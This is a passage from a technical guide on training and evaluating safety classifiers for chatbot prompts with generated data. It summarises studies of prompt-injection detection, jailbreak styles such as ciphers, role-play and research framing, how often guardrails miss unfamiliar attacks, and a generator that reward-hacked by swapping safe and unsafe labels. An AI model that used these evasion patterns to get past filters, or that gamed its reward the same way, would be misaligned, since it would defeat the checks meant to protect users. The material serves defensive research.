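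Lakara and colleagues then trained a 1-billion-parameter guardrail on either this data or data from a single pass through the generator. They tested it only on real prompts labeled by people. They report macro F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for violations and harmless prompts.

| Task | Test prompts | Macro F1, single pass | Macro F1, repeated feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection, financial search tool | 467 harmless, 114 violations | 0.86 | 0.92 |
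| Off-topic questions, cash management chatbot | 154 harmless, 46 violations | 0.45 | 0.66 |

The single-pass version scored 0.45 on the off-topic test, barely above the 0.44 a guardrail would get by never flagging anything. Feedback raised the score to 0.66, but accuracy was 76%, slightly below the 77% from flagging nothing. The prompt injection result is more useful. Accuracy rose from 92% to 95%, or about 17 more correct decisions out of 581.

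All the real prompts in this set-up are harmless and all the generated ones are violations, so a guardrail could do well in training by learning to spot machine-written text. That wouldn't help against human attackers. This shortcut is harder to learn when the generated prompts closely resemble real queries. The second model in the feedback loop confused the two distinctions as well. When Lakara and colleagues let its instructions change too, it drifted from judging whether a prompt was real to judging whether it was harmful, so they kept those instructions fixed.

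### Starting from the detector's errors

Most generated prompts don't improve a reasonably good detector, because it already classifies them correctly. In *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training*, Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues at Apple (2025) tried to generate only the difficult ones. Their detector was a language model with 300 million parameters, and their generator had 7 billion.

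The researchers first trained the detector on three public datasets and calculated its cross-entropy loss on each training prompt. This loss is highest when the detector is confident and wrong. They dropped the 20% of prompts with the highest loss, since many of those were probably mislabelled. From the rest, they took the prompts with above-average loss, trained the generator to write similar ones, and retrained the detector on 10,000 of the generator's outputs.

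Ilin and colleagues then added reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn a higher reward, and called this second procedure alignment. The generator wrote a batch of prompts, and the reward for each was the detector's penalty on it. Prompts that earned more than the batch average became more likely, while a further term kept the generator close to its previous version.

| Detector | F1 on ToxicChat | AUPRC on ToxicChat |
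|---|---|---|
| Before generated prompts | 0.686 | 0.737 |
| With prompts from the fine-tuned generator | 0.572 | 0.783 |
| With one round of reinforcement learning | 0.566 | 0.776 |
| With two rounds | 0.470 | 0.694 |

Training the generator with reinforcement learning produced a worse detector than ordinary fine-tuning did, and a second round made the detector much worse. With the fine-tuned generator, the detector ranked ToxicChat prompts better, but its F1 fell at the usual threshold, a loss that a new threshold might recover. On HarmBench, its F1 rose from 0.839 to 0.874. Because HarmBench contained only harmful prompts in this experiment, the detector could not flag harmless ones by mistake, so this increase means recall rose from 72% to 78%.

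The researchers read the generated prompts and found the cause: the generator had learned to write unsafe prompts when instructed to write safe ones, and the reverse. If the instructions ask for a safe prompt and the generator writes a dangerous one, the detector correctly classifies it as toxic. But the attached label is "safe", so the detector's penalty is large, and so is the generator's reward. Researchers call this reward hacking, because the reward goes up without the result it was supposed to encourage. Training the detector on these mislabeled prompts teaches it the wrong answers.

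With less restrictive versions of reinforcement learning, the generator also soon produced strings of repeated words and symbols when the rewards lacked variety. If the detector was poorly trained, the generator could fool it with trivial prompts that taught it nothing of general use.

Anyone who repeats the experiment should probably have an independent model check each label and give no reward when the label fails the check. This takes more compute and only works if the independent model is accurate on prompts that are difficult for the detector. In principle, reinforcement learning targets a detector's current weak points more directly than any other method, but the published results don't yet justify using it. Choosing difficult examples and fine-tuning a generator on them was simpler and gave better scores.

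### Why every route needs hard negatives

Training rewards a classifier for using any feature that separates the toxic prompts from the harmless ones, even if it has nothing to do with harm. Suppose a training set has 1,000 toxic prompts about stealing passwords and 1,000 harmless prompts, only 10 of which mention passwords. The rule "flag anything about passwords" is right 99.5% of the time, so learning a subtler rule would barely improve the classifier's accuracy. If we add 1,000 harmless prompts about resetting, storing and choosing passwords, the same rule is right only 66% of the time. To do better, the classifier has to learn the difference between stealing a password and resetting one.

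Generating more toxic prompts makes this problem worse unless the number of harmless prompts grows too. HarmAug asks only for harmful instructions, so the only harmless prompts it adds are those that Llama Guard 3 happened to label harmless. The refusals it generates teach the model about harmless answers rather than harmless prompts. Fence includes real harmless queries, but they are ordinary ones, since few customers of a cash management service ask anything that resembles an attack.

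With written rules, the list of permitted content serves this purpose, and Sharma and colleagues call it essential for limiting unnecessary refusals. Their prototype refused about 44% of traffic, whereas their improved method, using the same constitution, increased refusals by about 1.7%. They made the list of permitted content much longer, but they also adjusted the thresholds and added rewriting methods, so the list doesn't account for the whole reduction. The chemical-weapons classifiers still refused harmless chemistry questions more often than other questions.

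The form of the prompts matters as well as their topic. If a developer translates only the toxic prompts into Marathi, or rewrites only those as role-play stories, the classifier may learn that Marathi and role-play are signs of harm. The safest practice is to apply each rewriting method to both toxic and harmless prompts. Li and colleagues do this with translation, and the training data for Anthropic's prototype contained rewritten examples of both kinds.

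Hard negatives shouldn't displace other kinds of negative examples, however. For each type of risk, Li and colleagues use at most as many hard negatives as risky prompts. They fill the rest of the negative set with ordinary requests and prompts from other types of risk. Including prompts from other types of risk trains a data theft classifier, for example, not to flag malicious code, which has its own classifier.

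Labels are least reliable for these prompts. "How do thieves usually get hold of passwords?" could come from a worried customer or a thief, and two language models may well disagree on the label. Li and colleagues discard such cases, which keeps wrong labels out of the training data but also removes many of the most instructive examples. Their test set leaves out prompts on which seven models can't reach a majority, so the 4% false positive rate doesn't cover those prompts. A few hundred borderline prompts, labeled by people who know the operator's policy, would help with both training and testing.

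Ilin and colleagues use "hard negatives" in a second sense, for the detector's errors in general, including toxic prompts that it missed. Developers should therefore check whether the hard negatives in a data set are harmless.

### Choosing a route

The choice depends mainly on what the developer already has. A new service with a written policy and no attack data should start from rules, while one with thousands of labelled toxic prompts can start by asking a small model for more. Both would benefit from sampling their own harmless traffic early, because it is easy to collect and none of the generators can fully imitate it. Adding dozens of generators or training one on the detector's errors makes more sense later, once tests have shown which prompts the detector still gets wrong.

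The routes also combine well. Sharma and colleagues use rules for the content and known attacks for the form, while Li and colleagues start with definitions and then use their own best examples. The costs in this table are rough judgments based on the number of models and training runs.

| Starting material | Example | Cost | Gap most likely to remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled toxic prompts and a guardrail model to label new ones | Lee and colleagues | Low. A generator with 2 billion parameters was enough. | Unfamiliar forms such as ciphers, and harmless prompts on the same topics |
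| Lists of prohibited and permitted content | Sharma and colleagues | Medium to high, depending on how much rewriting and attack testing the developer does | Harms missing from the lists, and answers that look innocent without the question |
| Detailed definitions of each risk and access to many models | Li and colleagues | High. Dozens of models write the data and others label it repeatedly. | False alarms on harmless prompts from other sources, and attacks spread over several messages |
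| A few hundred real harmless prompts and a definition of violations | Lakara and colleagues | Low to medium. The loop changes instructions and retrains no generator. | Harmless prompts that resemble attacks, and violations that the definition doesn't describe |
| A working detector and a reliable way to check labels | Ilin and colleagues | High. The developer trains both the generator and the detector, perhaps several times. | Attacks that the generator never writes, and wrong labels on difficult prompts |

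## Checking generated prompts for near-copies and gaps

A generator can write 100,000 prompts within hours, but the number of prompts is a poor measure of their value as training data. Two faults are common. Near-copies repeat the seeds, or each other, with a word or two changed. Narrow data leaves out whole topics or forms, even if the wording varies. For example, 5,000 different burglary questions in plain English may include no near-copies and still be very narrow.

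A near-copy mostly repeats what the detector has already learned from the original. In *ToxiGAN*, Li, Fillies and Paschke (2026) kept only half of the training data from four hate speech collections and tried several ways of replacing the missing toxic texts. With BERT, a small language model, as the classifier, the average F1 on hateful texts was 0.440 without replacements. Adding exact copies of the remaining toxic texts raised it to 0.446, and restoring the missing ones raised it to 0.464.

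Near-copies can also inflate test scores. Suppose a generator writes nine near-copies of each seed, and the developer splits all the prompts at random into equal training and test halves. Each prompt in the test half then has about a 99.8% chance (1 − 0.5⁹) of having at least one of its nine other versions in the training half. A detector that had memorised its training prompts would therefore do well on the test. The developer can prevent this by splitting the seeds into training and test sets before generating the near-copies.

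Gaps are harder to notice because a test set with the same gaps won't reveal them. In *PersonaHate*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a hate speech detector on 10,000 texts about five identity groups, all from one generator. Its F1 was 0.884 on a benchmark written by language models, but only 0.645 to 0.697 on three benchmarks written by people. The human-written benchmarks are harder, since even the detector trained on the broadest set scored 0.709 to 0.788 on them. But a developer who tested only on model-written text would not have seen the lower scores.

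### Counting repeated wording

The simplest check counts n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. *What Matters in LLM-generated Data* (2025) uses this measure:

Distinct-n = number of different n-grams / total number of n-grams

"Write an insult about my boss" and "Write an insult about my neighbour" each contain five two-word runs. The prompts share four of these, so six of the ten runs are different and distinct-2 is 0.6. A third prompt, "gimme a sick burn for the guy next door", adds eight new runs and raises distinct-2 to 14/18, or 0.78.

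Distinct-n tends to fall as a data set grows, because common word pairs repeat, so a developer should compare samples of equal size, such as 1,000 generated prompts and 1,000 real ones. A high score doesn't mean that the prompts make sense, since random words would get a nearly perfect one.

Self-BLEU measures how much of each text's wording also appears in the rest of the set, so a lower score means more varied wording. *Useful Diversity or Hallucinated Variety?* (2026), a study of generated shopping queries, calls it the more reliable of the two measures for a fixed pool of texts. Because Self-BLEU is an average, it can hide a single overused word. Listing the most common words and opening phrases takes a minute and often reveals the problem.

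### One swear word, 15,000 times

Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko (2025), in *‹think› So let's replace this phrase with insult... ‹/think›*, found this kind of repetition in generated toxic text. They studied how to rewrite toxic text neutrally rather than detect it. They had language models add insults to harmless sentences, then trained another model to reverse the change. That model's score combined how inoffensive, faithful and fluent its rewrites were.

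The model trained on human-written toxic text scored 0.481. All ten models trained on generated text did worse, by 0.022 to 0.159, which the researchers attribute to the generated text's narrow vocabulary. One generator, Qwen3 32B, used a single swear word 15,413 times, while the most common swear word in the human data appeared 6,080 times. The human data also contained 390 different insults, compared with 293 to 386 in the generated sets.

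However, the number of different insults explains little of the loss. The subject matter of the pairs and how faithfully they preserved meaning seem to have mattered more. The generated set with the most distinct insults, 386, led to a score 0.143 below the human baseline, while the set with the fewest, 293, led to a score 0.030 below. The five largest losses all came from sets based on negative film reviews, and the test sentences came from a different collection. Models trained on these sets were much worse at preserving meaning, probably because the generators often changed what a review said when they added insults to it.

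Repetition may be more harmful in a detector's training data, where the classifier can learn to rely on the repeated word.

### Comparing meanings

Embeddings can find near-copies that use different words. For a generated prompt x, two similarities are useful:

similarity to the seeds = highest cos(x, s) over all seeds s

similarity within the set = highest cos(x, y) over all other generated prompts y

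The figures in this example are invented.

| Generated prompt | Similarity to nearest seed | Similarity to nearest generated prompt |
|---|---|---|
| How can I guess my boss's password? | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| Ways to read a colleague's private email | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Get me a stranger's home address | 0.45 | 0.97 |
| Find a stranger's home address for me | 0.44 | 0.97 |

The password prompt nearly repeats a seed. The two address prompts are unlike any seed but nearly identical to each other, so a check against the seeds alone would keep both. With a similarity limit of 0.95, the developer would drop the password prompt and one of the address prompts.

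*Fidelity, Diversity, and Privacy* (2026) uses the same limit for generated clinical reports, where a near-copy could expose a patient's record. It counts a generated report as plagiarised if the cosine distance (1 minus the similarity) to the nearest real report is below 0.05. The right limit depends on the embedding model, as with ToxicDetector's threshold of 0.8 for concepts, so it is best to read some pairs on either side of a limit before adopting it.

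The average similarity over all pairs of prompts can hide near-copies in a whole set, as it can for a single concept. For example, four prompts might form two pairs of near-copies, with a similarity of 0.98 inside each pair and 0.30 between prompts from different pairs. The average over all six combinations is only 0.53, while the average similarity to the nearest neighbour is 0.98. *MetaSynth* (2025) reports both kinds of average, as distances rather than similarities.

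Word-based and embedding-based measures of variety can also disagree. Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, compared human and model-written answers to general questions. On a scale from 0 to 100 based on Self-BLEU, where higher means more varied, the human answers scored 89 and the models' answers 80. The average distances between embeddings were almost the same, at 0.97 and 0.95. The models' answers were about as varied in meaning but more repetitive in wording, and a developer who used only embeddings would have missed most of that difference.

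Similarity filters can create gaps. A good multilingual embedding model places the German translation of a prompt very close to the original, so a strict filter would delete it as a near-copy. But the translation is a new form, and the detector may need it in its training data. The developer should therefore apply the filter separately within each combination of topic and form.

### Counting over a grid

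To find missing combinations, a developer can list the topics and forms that the detector should handle and count the prompts in each cell of the resulting grid:

coverage = cells with at least m prompts / all relevant cells

Suppose a grid crosses seven topics, as in ToxicDetector's data, with eight forms: plain instruction, question, slang, misspelling, foreign language, cipher, role-play and appeal to authority. The grid has 56 cells. A generator then writes 5,000 plainly worded instructions, spread evenly over the topics.

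| Form | Prompts per topic | Cells filled |
|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction | About 714 | 7 of 7 |
| The other seven forms | 0 | 0 of 49 |
| All forms | About 714 | 7 of 56, or 12.5% |

A similarity filter compares only the prompts that exist, so it can't detect empty cells in the grid. Coverage would be 12.5% even if every pair of prompts passed the filter. The same 5,000 prompts spread evenly over the whole grid would give about 89 per cell.

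The minimum m stops a few examples from counting as coverage. If m is 1, adding one German prompt per topic would raise coverage to 25%, but seven prompts are hardly enough to teach a detector German. If m is 50, coverage stays at 12.5%. The developer should also check how uneven the counts are. Zhang and colleagues found that the three most common target groups in HateXplain, a widely used hate speech collection, account for 44.4% of its labelled examples, while the ten rarest account for 2.7%.

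Sorting thousands of prompts into cells by hand is slow, so a language model can do it while a person checks a sample. The harmless prompts need a grid too, so that no form appears only in toxic examples.

A full cell can still cover too few topics. "Illegal activities, plain instruction" might hold 700 prompts about burglary and none about fraud. A developer who has some real toxic prompts can look for such gaps by finding the nearest generated prompt to each real one. Zhang and colleagues use a related measure called fill distance, which is the distance from the worst-covered reference text to its nearest generated text. If three real prompts have similarities of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.30 to their nearest generated prompts, the fill distance is 1 − 0.30 = 0.70. One odd prompt can determine this figure, so it helps to read the ten worst-covered prompts as well.

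### Does broader coverage improve a detector?

Zhang and colleagues varied the number of identity groups and generators while holding the number of training texts at 2,000 or 10,000. The average is over all four benchmarks, and the last column is for a collection of tweets, one of the human-written benchmarks.

| Training texts | Identity groups | Generators | Average F1 | F1 on tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
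| 2,000 | 1 | 1 | 0.645 | 0.485 |
| 2,000 | 1 | 8 | 0.708 | 0.624 |
| 2,000 | 34 | 8 | 0.726 | 0.669 |
| 10,000 | 5 | 1 | 0.724 | 0.678 |
| 10,000 | 34 | 1 | 0.747 | 0.728 |
| 10,000 | 5 | 8 | 0.764 | 0.761 |

The broadest set of 2,000 texts did as well as the narrowest set of 10,000. The averages in the paper's discussion differ from those in its table, but they put the six sets in the same order. The averages imply that F1 on the model-written benchmark stayed between about 0.84 and 0.89 across all six sets, while F1 on the tweets rose from 0.485 to 0.761. Most of the benefit of broader data therefore did not show up in tests on generated text.

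The paper attributes a gain of 10.2 points to broader group coverage, but it compares 2,000 texts about one group with 10,000 texts about 34. When the datasets were the same size, adding groups raised the average by only 1.8 to 2.3 points. Adding generators raised it by 4.0 to 6.3 points, so the stylistic variety from using several models seems to have helped more than covering additional groups. The texts are hateful statements, not requests to a chatbot, so the sizes of these gains may not carry over to toxic prompts.

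### Mixed results with generated toxic text

Studies differ on whether adding generated toxic text to training data helps, partly because they address different questions. Wullach, Adler and Minkov (2021), in *Fight Fire with Fire*, kept all their human-labelled examples and added generated ones. For each of five hate speech collections, they trained one copy of GPT-2, an early language model, on the hateful texts and another on the harmless ones. Both copies then generated new texts, and a classifier removed those from the first copy that it didn't classify as hateful.

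In *The Parrot Dilemma*, Møller, Dalsgaard and colleagues (2023) tested whether generated text could replace human labels. They kept 10% of the human-labelled examples, had GPT-4 write nine similar texts for each, and compared the result with the full human-labelled set. *ToxiLab* (2024) compares generators, including versions of the open model Mistral that the researchers trained further on harmful text. In the *ToxiGAN* experiment, half of the data was missing, and each method had to make up for it.

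| Study and generator | Real data in training | F1 with generated text | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wullach and colleagues, GPT-2 | All | 0.794 | 0.729 with real data alone |
| Møller and colleagues, GPT-4 | 10% | 0.570 | 0.776 with all the real data |
| *ToxiGAN*, prompted GPT-4.1 | Half | 0.427 | 0.440 with that half alone |
| *ToxiGAN*, its own generator | Half | 0.467 | 0.440 with that half alone |
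| *ToxiLab*, Mistral trained on hate speech only | Some | 0.590 | 0.608 with ordinary Mistral |
| *ToxiLab*, Mistral trained on mixed harms | Some | 0.672 | 0.608 with ordinary Mistral |

The figures from *ToxiGAN* and from Wullach and colleagues are averages over several collections, with BERT as the classifier. The figure from Møller and colleagues is the average of the F1 scores for offensive and inoffensive comments in Danish, so it isn't directly comparable with the others.

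The studies disagree partly because they made different comparisons. GPT-4's texts were a poor substitute for real Danish comments, but they could still be better than nothing. *ToxiLab*'s main results include no classifier trained on real data alone, so they show which generator worked best but not whether generated text helped.

#### Scarce examples

Generated text seems most useful where real examples are scarce. In Møller and colleagues' task with 13 emotions, some of them rare, the score rose from 0.145 with human labels to 0.158 with GPT-4's texts and 0.191 with Llama 2's. They also balanced the emotions before generating, which may explain some of the gain. A developer with thousands of fraud prompts and twenty about self-harm is in a similar position, and should probably focus generation on self-harm.

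Wullach and colleagues had about 1,000 to 6,000 hateful examples per collection. Adding 10,000 generated texts raised the average F1 from 0.729 to 0.782, and adding 80,000 raised it to 0.803, slightly higher than with 240,000. Adding human-labelled texts from the other four collections raised it only to 0.776. Those collections came from other sources and may define hate differently, so human-written text isn't necessarily better.

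#### Real data and the generator

Keeping real examples in the training set is sensible, but it isn't always essential and doesn't guarantee a gain, as the GPT-4.1 result shows. Zhang and colleagues' best small detector was trained only on generated text and had an average F1 of 0.775, close to the 0.797 of GPT-4o-mini used directly as a classifier.

The generator's own training may matter more. GPT-2 was first trained on real hateful posts, and so were *ToxiGAN*'s small generators. *ToxiGAN* uses a chatbot only to write neutral sentences. Its training alternates between moving the generated text away from those sentences and making it harder for a second network to distinguish from real toxic text. GPT-2 and *ToxiGAN* both did better than prompting GPT-4.1 for toxic text, but the paper links to the small "nano" version, so a larger model might have done better.

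Training a generator on real toxic text can also make it narrower. In *ToxiLab*, training Mistral on hate speech alone slightly reduced the classifier's F1 on hate speech, while training it on a mixture of hate, violence and sexual content increased it. The mixture contained no self-harm content, and F1 on self-harm fell from 0.593 after one pass through the training data to 0.541 after five. The mixture also lacked political content, but F1 on that category stayed at about 0.93, so a gap in the data doesn't always lower F1.

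Many of the differences are also small. In the *ToxiGAN* experiment, restoring all the real toxic texts added only 0.024 to the BERT classifier's F1. Translating the remaining texts into German and back gave an F1 of 0.456, about the same as the 0.455 from a language model that saw five real examples.

### Why generators produce narrow sets

Safety training is one cause, because it makes models refuse some requests and soften their answers to others. Zhang and colleagues gave eight models the same prompts, which asked for a fictional character's views about an identity group. Llama 3.1 8B gave usable answers to 99.2% of them and Claude 3 Haiku to 12.3%. Refusals also vary by topic. In *ToxiLab*, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 succeeded at least 85% of the time with political content but at most 10% of the time with hate speech. A developer who collects whatever the model produces will have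 the fewest examples of the topics it refuses most.

Softened answers are harder to spot than refusals. One of *ToxiLab*'s generated insults reads "Sir, I would like to insult you, but I must remain polite." A program that looks for standard refusal phrases could easily miss this and leave it labelled "toxic". Li, Fillies and Paschke suggest that such softened text explains the weak results with GPT-4.1, but they didn't test this.

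Language models also tend to repeat phrases. A model picks each word according to its probability, so a likely opening such as "How can I" recurs in many prompts. Qwen3 32B overused one word even after Pletenev and colleagues had disabled its refusals. Training a generator for too long can make the repetition worse, and *ToxiLab* reports that its generator repeated whole sentences.

Seed examples also limit what a model generates. Møller and colleagues showed GPT-4 and Llama 2 one example and asked for nine similar ones. The models changed much of the wording but kept the meaning close to the original, as instructed. A topic missing from the seeds is therefore likely to stay missing, like a topic left out of a written policy.

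A developer can fill some gaps by naming an empty cell in the instructions, such as "a question about investment scams, in slang". Zhang and colleagues instead varied the speaker by giving the generator short descriptions of imaginary people, more than half of them inferred from real posts on the forum 4chan. With GPT-4o-mini, the average distance between generated texts rose from 0.42 to 0.58, and the fill distance fell from 0.81 to 0.67. Neither method helps if the model refuses the request, so the developer may need a different generator for some cells.

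### When variety goes too far

Pushing a generator hard for novelty can produce prompts that are off topic or mislabeled. *Increasing Diversity While Maintaining Accuracy* (Chung, Kamar and Amershi, 2023) tested two ways of making GPT-3's output more varied on eight ordinary classification tasks, such as telling positive film reviews from negative ones.

One method was to raise the generator's temperature setting, which makes unlikely words more likely. If three possible next words have probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, a temperature of 1.3 changes these to about 83%, 14% and 3%. The other method, logit suppression, lowers the probability of words that the generator has already used often.

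Both methods made the texts more varied but increased the share with wrong labels, and logit suppression hurt label accuracy more. The same could happen with toxic prompts. If a generator has to write about password theft while avoiding "steal" and "password", it may produce "How do I get back into my own account?" That question would still be labeled "toxic", so the detector would learn to flag a harmless question.

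Each method alone still improved the classifiers, but combining them added little. When Chung and colleagues corrected all the wrong labels in the most varied data, accuracy rose by 14.4 percentage points. Removing off-topic texts didn't help, possibly because it left fewer training examples. It is therefore usually best to relabel a mislabelled prompt, especially since a harmless prompt that the generator meant to be toxic can make a good hard negative.

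Strict label checks can also remove useful examples. Wullach and colleagues' filter discarded about two-thirds of the generated hate speech. They had trained it on the original examples, so it probably removed some unusual hate speech worth keeping. Zhang and colleagues tested six automatic judges on human-labelled posts. Requiring four judges to vote "hate" caught 91.8% of the hateful posts, while requiring all six caught only 30.7%.

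It makes sense to measure the variety of generated data together with the performance of a classifier trained on it, as *Multi-Sample Prompting and Actor-Critic Prompt Optimization for Diverse Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) does. If variety rises while performance on real prompts falls, the new prompts are probably off topic or mislabelled.

### An acceptance checklist

The numbers here are starting points for a developer to adjust.

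1. Split the seeds into training and test groups before generating, and delete any training prompt that nearly repeats a test prompt.
2. Within each cell of the grid, remove near-copies of the seeds and of other generated prompts. Read 50 pairs around the similarity limit to check that it is sensible.
3. Compare distinct-2 and the most common words and openings with those of an equally large sample of real prompts.
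4. Count toxic and harmless prompts in every cell. Generate more for any relevant cell with fewer than 50 of either, and record the refusal rate there.
5. Have a person read 20 random prompts per cell, correct wrong labels and note softened or off-topic text. If more than one in 20 labels is wrong, check the whole cell.
6. Train the detector with and without the generated prompts, and once more with cheap alterations such as translation into another language and back. Compare recall on real prompts in each cell at the same false positive rate, and accept the generated set only if it beats both alternatives.

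## Testing the detector on prompts unlike its training data

The usual way to test a detector is to shuffle the labelled prompts, train on most of them and test on the rest. This random split measures how well the detector handles prompts similar to its training data. An operator also needs to know how well it will handle next month's prompts, some of which will ask for things, or use disguises, that the training data lacks. Scores on a random split usually overestimate performance on next month's prompts, sometimes by a wide margin.

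### Why random splits give inflated scores

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured how much worse a detector does on data sets it wasn't trained on, using 18 data sets with about 105,000 prompts. The detector was a linear probe on the internal vectors of Llama-3.1 8B. It was scored by AUC, the chance that it ranks a random malicious prompt above a random harmless one, which is 0.5 for guessing. When the prompts were split at random into training and test sets, the AUC was 0.996. When Fomin instead held out each data set in turn and trained on the others, the AUC fell to 0.912, which means the detector ranked a harmless prompt above a malicious one about 22 times as often.

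The main reason is that prompts from one source resemble each other. Six of the data sets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones. For example, all the emails in the training data were harmless, so a detector can learn to treat text formatted like a company email as harmless without learning anything about attacks. Fomin trained a second classifier to identify which data set a prompt came from, and it was right 96.6% of the time. ToxicDetector may have had the same advantage, since its toxic prompts came from benchmarks and its harmless ones from chats.

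The gap still averaged 12.5 percentage points on five data sets that contain both kinds of prompt, so single-label data sets don't fully explain it. The data sets differ in style and in what their creators counted as malicious, so part of the loss may come from disagreement about labels. Pooling may account for a little more, because the 0.912 combines scores from many separately trained detectors whose scales can differ. Fomin tried several standard remedies, such as giving some prompts more weight in training, but none closed the gap.

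### Stricter ways to split the data

For a stricter test, the developer decides what should be new to the detector, then removes every example of it from the training data.

| Held out | What the test measures | What else to remove from training |
|---|---|---|
| One harm category | Recall on a harm that nobody thought to include | Concept prompts and hard negatives on that topic |
| One jailbreak style | Recall on an unfamiliar disguise | Close relatives of the style, such as other ciphers |
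| One language | How far training in other languages carries over | Text that mixes in the held-out language |
| Everything after a date | How quickly the detector goes out of date | Prompts generated from later examples |
| One data source | Whether the detector relies on a collection's style | Copies of its prompts in other collections |

Holding out a subject means removing its hard negatives, the harmless prompts that resemble toxic ones, from the training data too. If a developer removes only the toxic prompts about fraud, the detector learns that fraud is a harmless subject, and the test underestimates how well it handles new subjects. The test set also needs harmless prompts from the held-out group. Without them, a detector that flags everything in German would have perfect recall on German prompts, and the test would miss its false positives.

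Published tests rarely hold out content and form together. Sharma and colleagues held out jailbreak techniques but not topics, and Liu and colleagues tested ToxicDetector in unfamiliar templates but on seven familiar harm categories. Holding out both for those seven categories would take seven training runs, each without one category. The developer should look at the worst result as well as the average.

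In all these designs, a seed and its rewrites must all go in either the training set or the test set. If a developer has 1,000 seeds with 20 rewrites each and puts 200 seeds in the test set, the test set contains 4,200 prompts. A detector tends to catch or miss the versions of one request together, so the result may be hardly more precise than one from 200 unrelated prompts. Grouping by seed also lets the developer measure the effect of one form of rewriting, such as translation. If the detector catches 90% of the 200 test seeds in English and 60% of them in German, the change of language lowers the detection rate by 30 percentage points.

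In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless queries from February to December 2023 and trained a detector on the first month of data. Its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months.

The decline is mild, perhaps partly because of how the data set was built. The researchers recreated some of each day's jailbreak traffic by sampling from an archived website, favoring jailbreaks with more votes, so popular old jailbreaks kept appearing in the later months. The miss rate is probably higher for jailbreaks that first appeared after the training month, and a developer should report it separately. The age of the underlying language model also matters, because a model released after the cut-off date may have been trained on web pages about the later jailbreaks.

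*Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (2025) combines several of these precautions. Its researchers removed duplicates within and between data sets, then kept nine whole data sets, containing 10,327 harmless and 376 malicious prompts, out of training. This separation holds only for the detectors they trained themselves. Testers often can't find out which public prompts someone else's guardrail model was trained on, so only unpublished prompts are sure to be new to it.

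### Ten guardrail models on 145 new prompts

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guardrail models on 1,445 prompts, 1,300 from public collections and 145 new. Many of the new prompts present a request as research, security testing or customer service. Qwen3Guard-8B, the most accurate model overall, fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones, while Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B lost only 6.5 points. Young concludes that all the models did substantially worse on new attacks and that buyers should judge guardrails mainly by how well they generalise.

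The two accuracy figures aren't directly comparable, because about 500 of the public prompts are harmless but only 10 of the new ones are. A guardrail that lets nearly everything through would score fairly well on the public prompts and terribly on the new ones, even if it detected harmful prompts equally well in both sets. Young also reports each model's accuracy on all harmful and all harmless prompts, which is enough to calculate recall on each set. The ranges in this table cover every possible result on the ten harmless new prompts.

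| Guardrail model | Accuracy, public → new | Harmful prompts caught, public | Harmful prompts caught, new | Harmless prompts misjudged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% → 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% | 9% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% → 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% | 8% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% → 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% | 12% |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.9% → 51.0% | 58–59% | 47–55% | 36% |
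| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% → 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% | 34% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% → 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% | 3% |

Qwen3Guard's decline is real, since its recall fell by at least 54 points. But LlamaGuard-3-8B's apparent loss of 26 points could come entirely from the different mix of prompts, since it caught about a fifth of both the public and the new harmful prompts. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's small loss could also come entirely from the mix.

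Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B is still a poor choice for most operators, although Young suggests that it may suit services that expect new attacks. It catches about half of the harmful prompts and wrongly flags a third of the harmless ones. In 11.1% of cases it answered the prompt instead of classifying it, and once it wrote a complete fake news article. The two models with the best recall on new prompts also wrongly flag harmless prompts most often, so their recall may be higher only because they flag more prompts of every kind.

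#### Did the public prompts leak into training?

Young raises the possibility that Qwen3Guard declined because its training data included the public prompts or close copies of them, but accepts that the study can't prove it. The results fit a simpler explanation at least as well, which is that the new prompts are of a different kind.

JailbreakBench, one of the public collections, contains blunt requests, such as one for a phishing email. The new set includes a question about how a company would detect slow damage to its machinery, and a plea for a late refund because of a death in the family. There is no obvious reason for a general-purpose guardrail to block the refund request, which is a matter for the shop's policy, and the guardrail may not have had access to that policy.

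The results for the other public prompts are also evidence that leakage isn't the whole explanation. Averaged over all the models, the error rate was between 9% and 28% on the JailbreakBench categories but about 55% on two public collections of jailbreaks. Some of those jailbreaks had been online since 2022, so if leakage were enough to make prompts easy, the models should have done well on them too.

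Some of the labels are debatable. "What household chemicals should never be mixed together?" is one of ten borderline prompts, most of which are labelled harmful, judging by the reported errors. The annotators agreed closely, but an operator with a different policy might reasonably disagree with them. Wrong labels could account for only part of the decline, though. If 45 of the 135 prompts labelled harmful were really harmless and Qwen3Guard had correctly let all 45 through, its recall on the remaining 90 would still be only 43% to 54%.

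The sample of 145 prompts is large enough to support the main result, since its margin of error is about 8 points, far less than Qwen3Guard's decline. Results for individual types of attack are less certain because several types have only ten prompts. The set also favours tricks that the researchers expected to work, so the miss rate of two-thirds is not an estimate for ordinary traffic.

A third set of prompts, newly written in the blunt style of JailbreakBench, would help to separate the two explanations. If Qwen3Guard caught 90% of them, leakage would be an unlikely cause, and the developer should add more indirect requests to the training data. If it caught far fewer, the public scores would be unreliable even for familiar kinds of prompt.

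### Filters before and after the chatbot

Xin and colleagues are more optimistic about existing filters. They tested jailbreaks against the full setup, with one filter on the prompt and another on the answer.

Without a filter, four jailbreak techniques succeeded against a Mistral chatbot in 67% to 99% of attempts. When LlamaGuard checked the prompts, between 0% and 15% of attempts got past it and also jailbroke the chatbot. With OpenAI's reasoning model o3 as the filter, at most 2% did. Checking the chatbot's answers as well could stop some of the rest.

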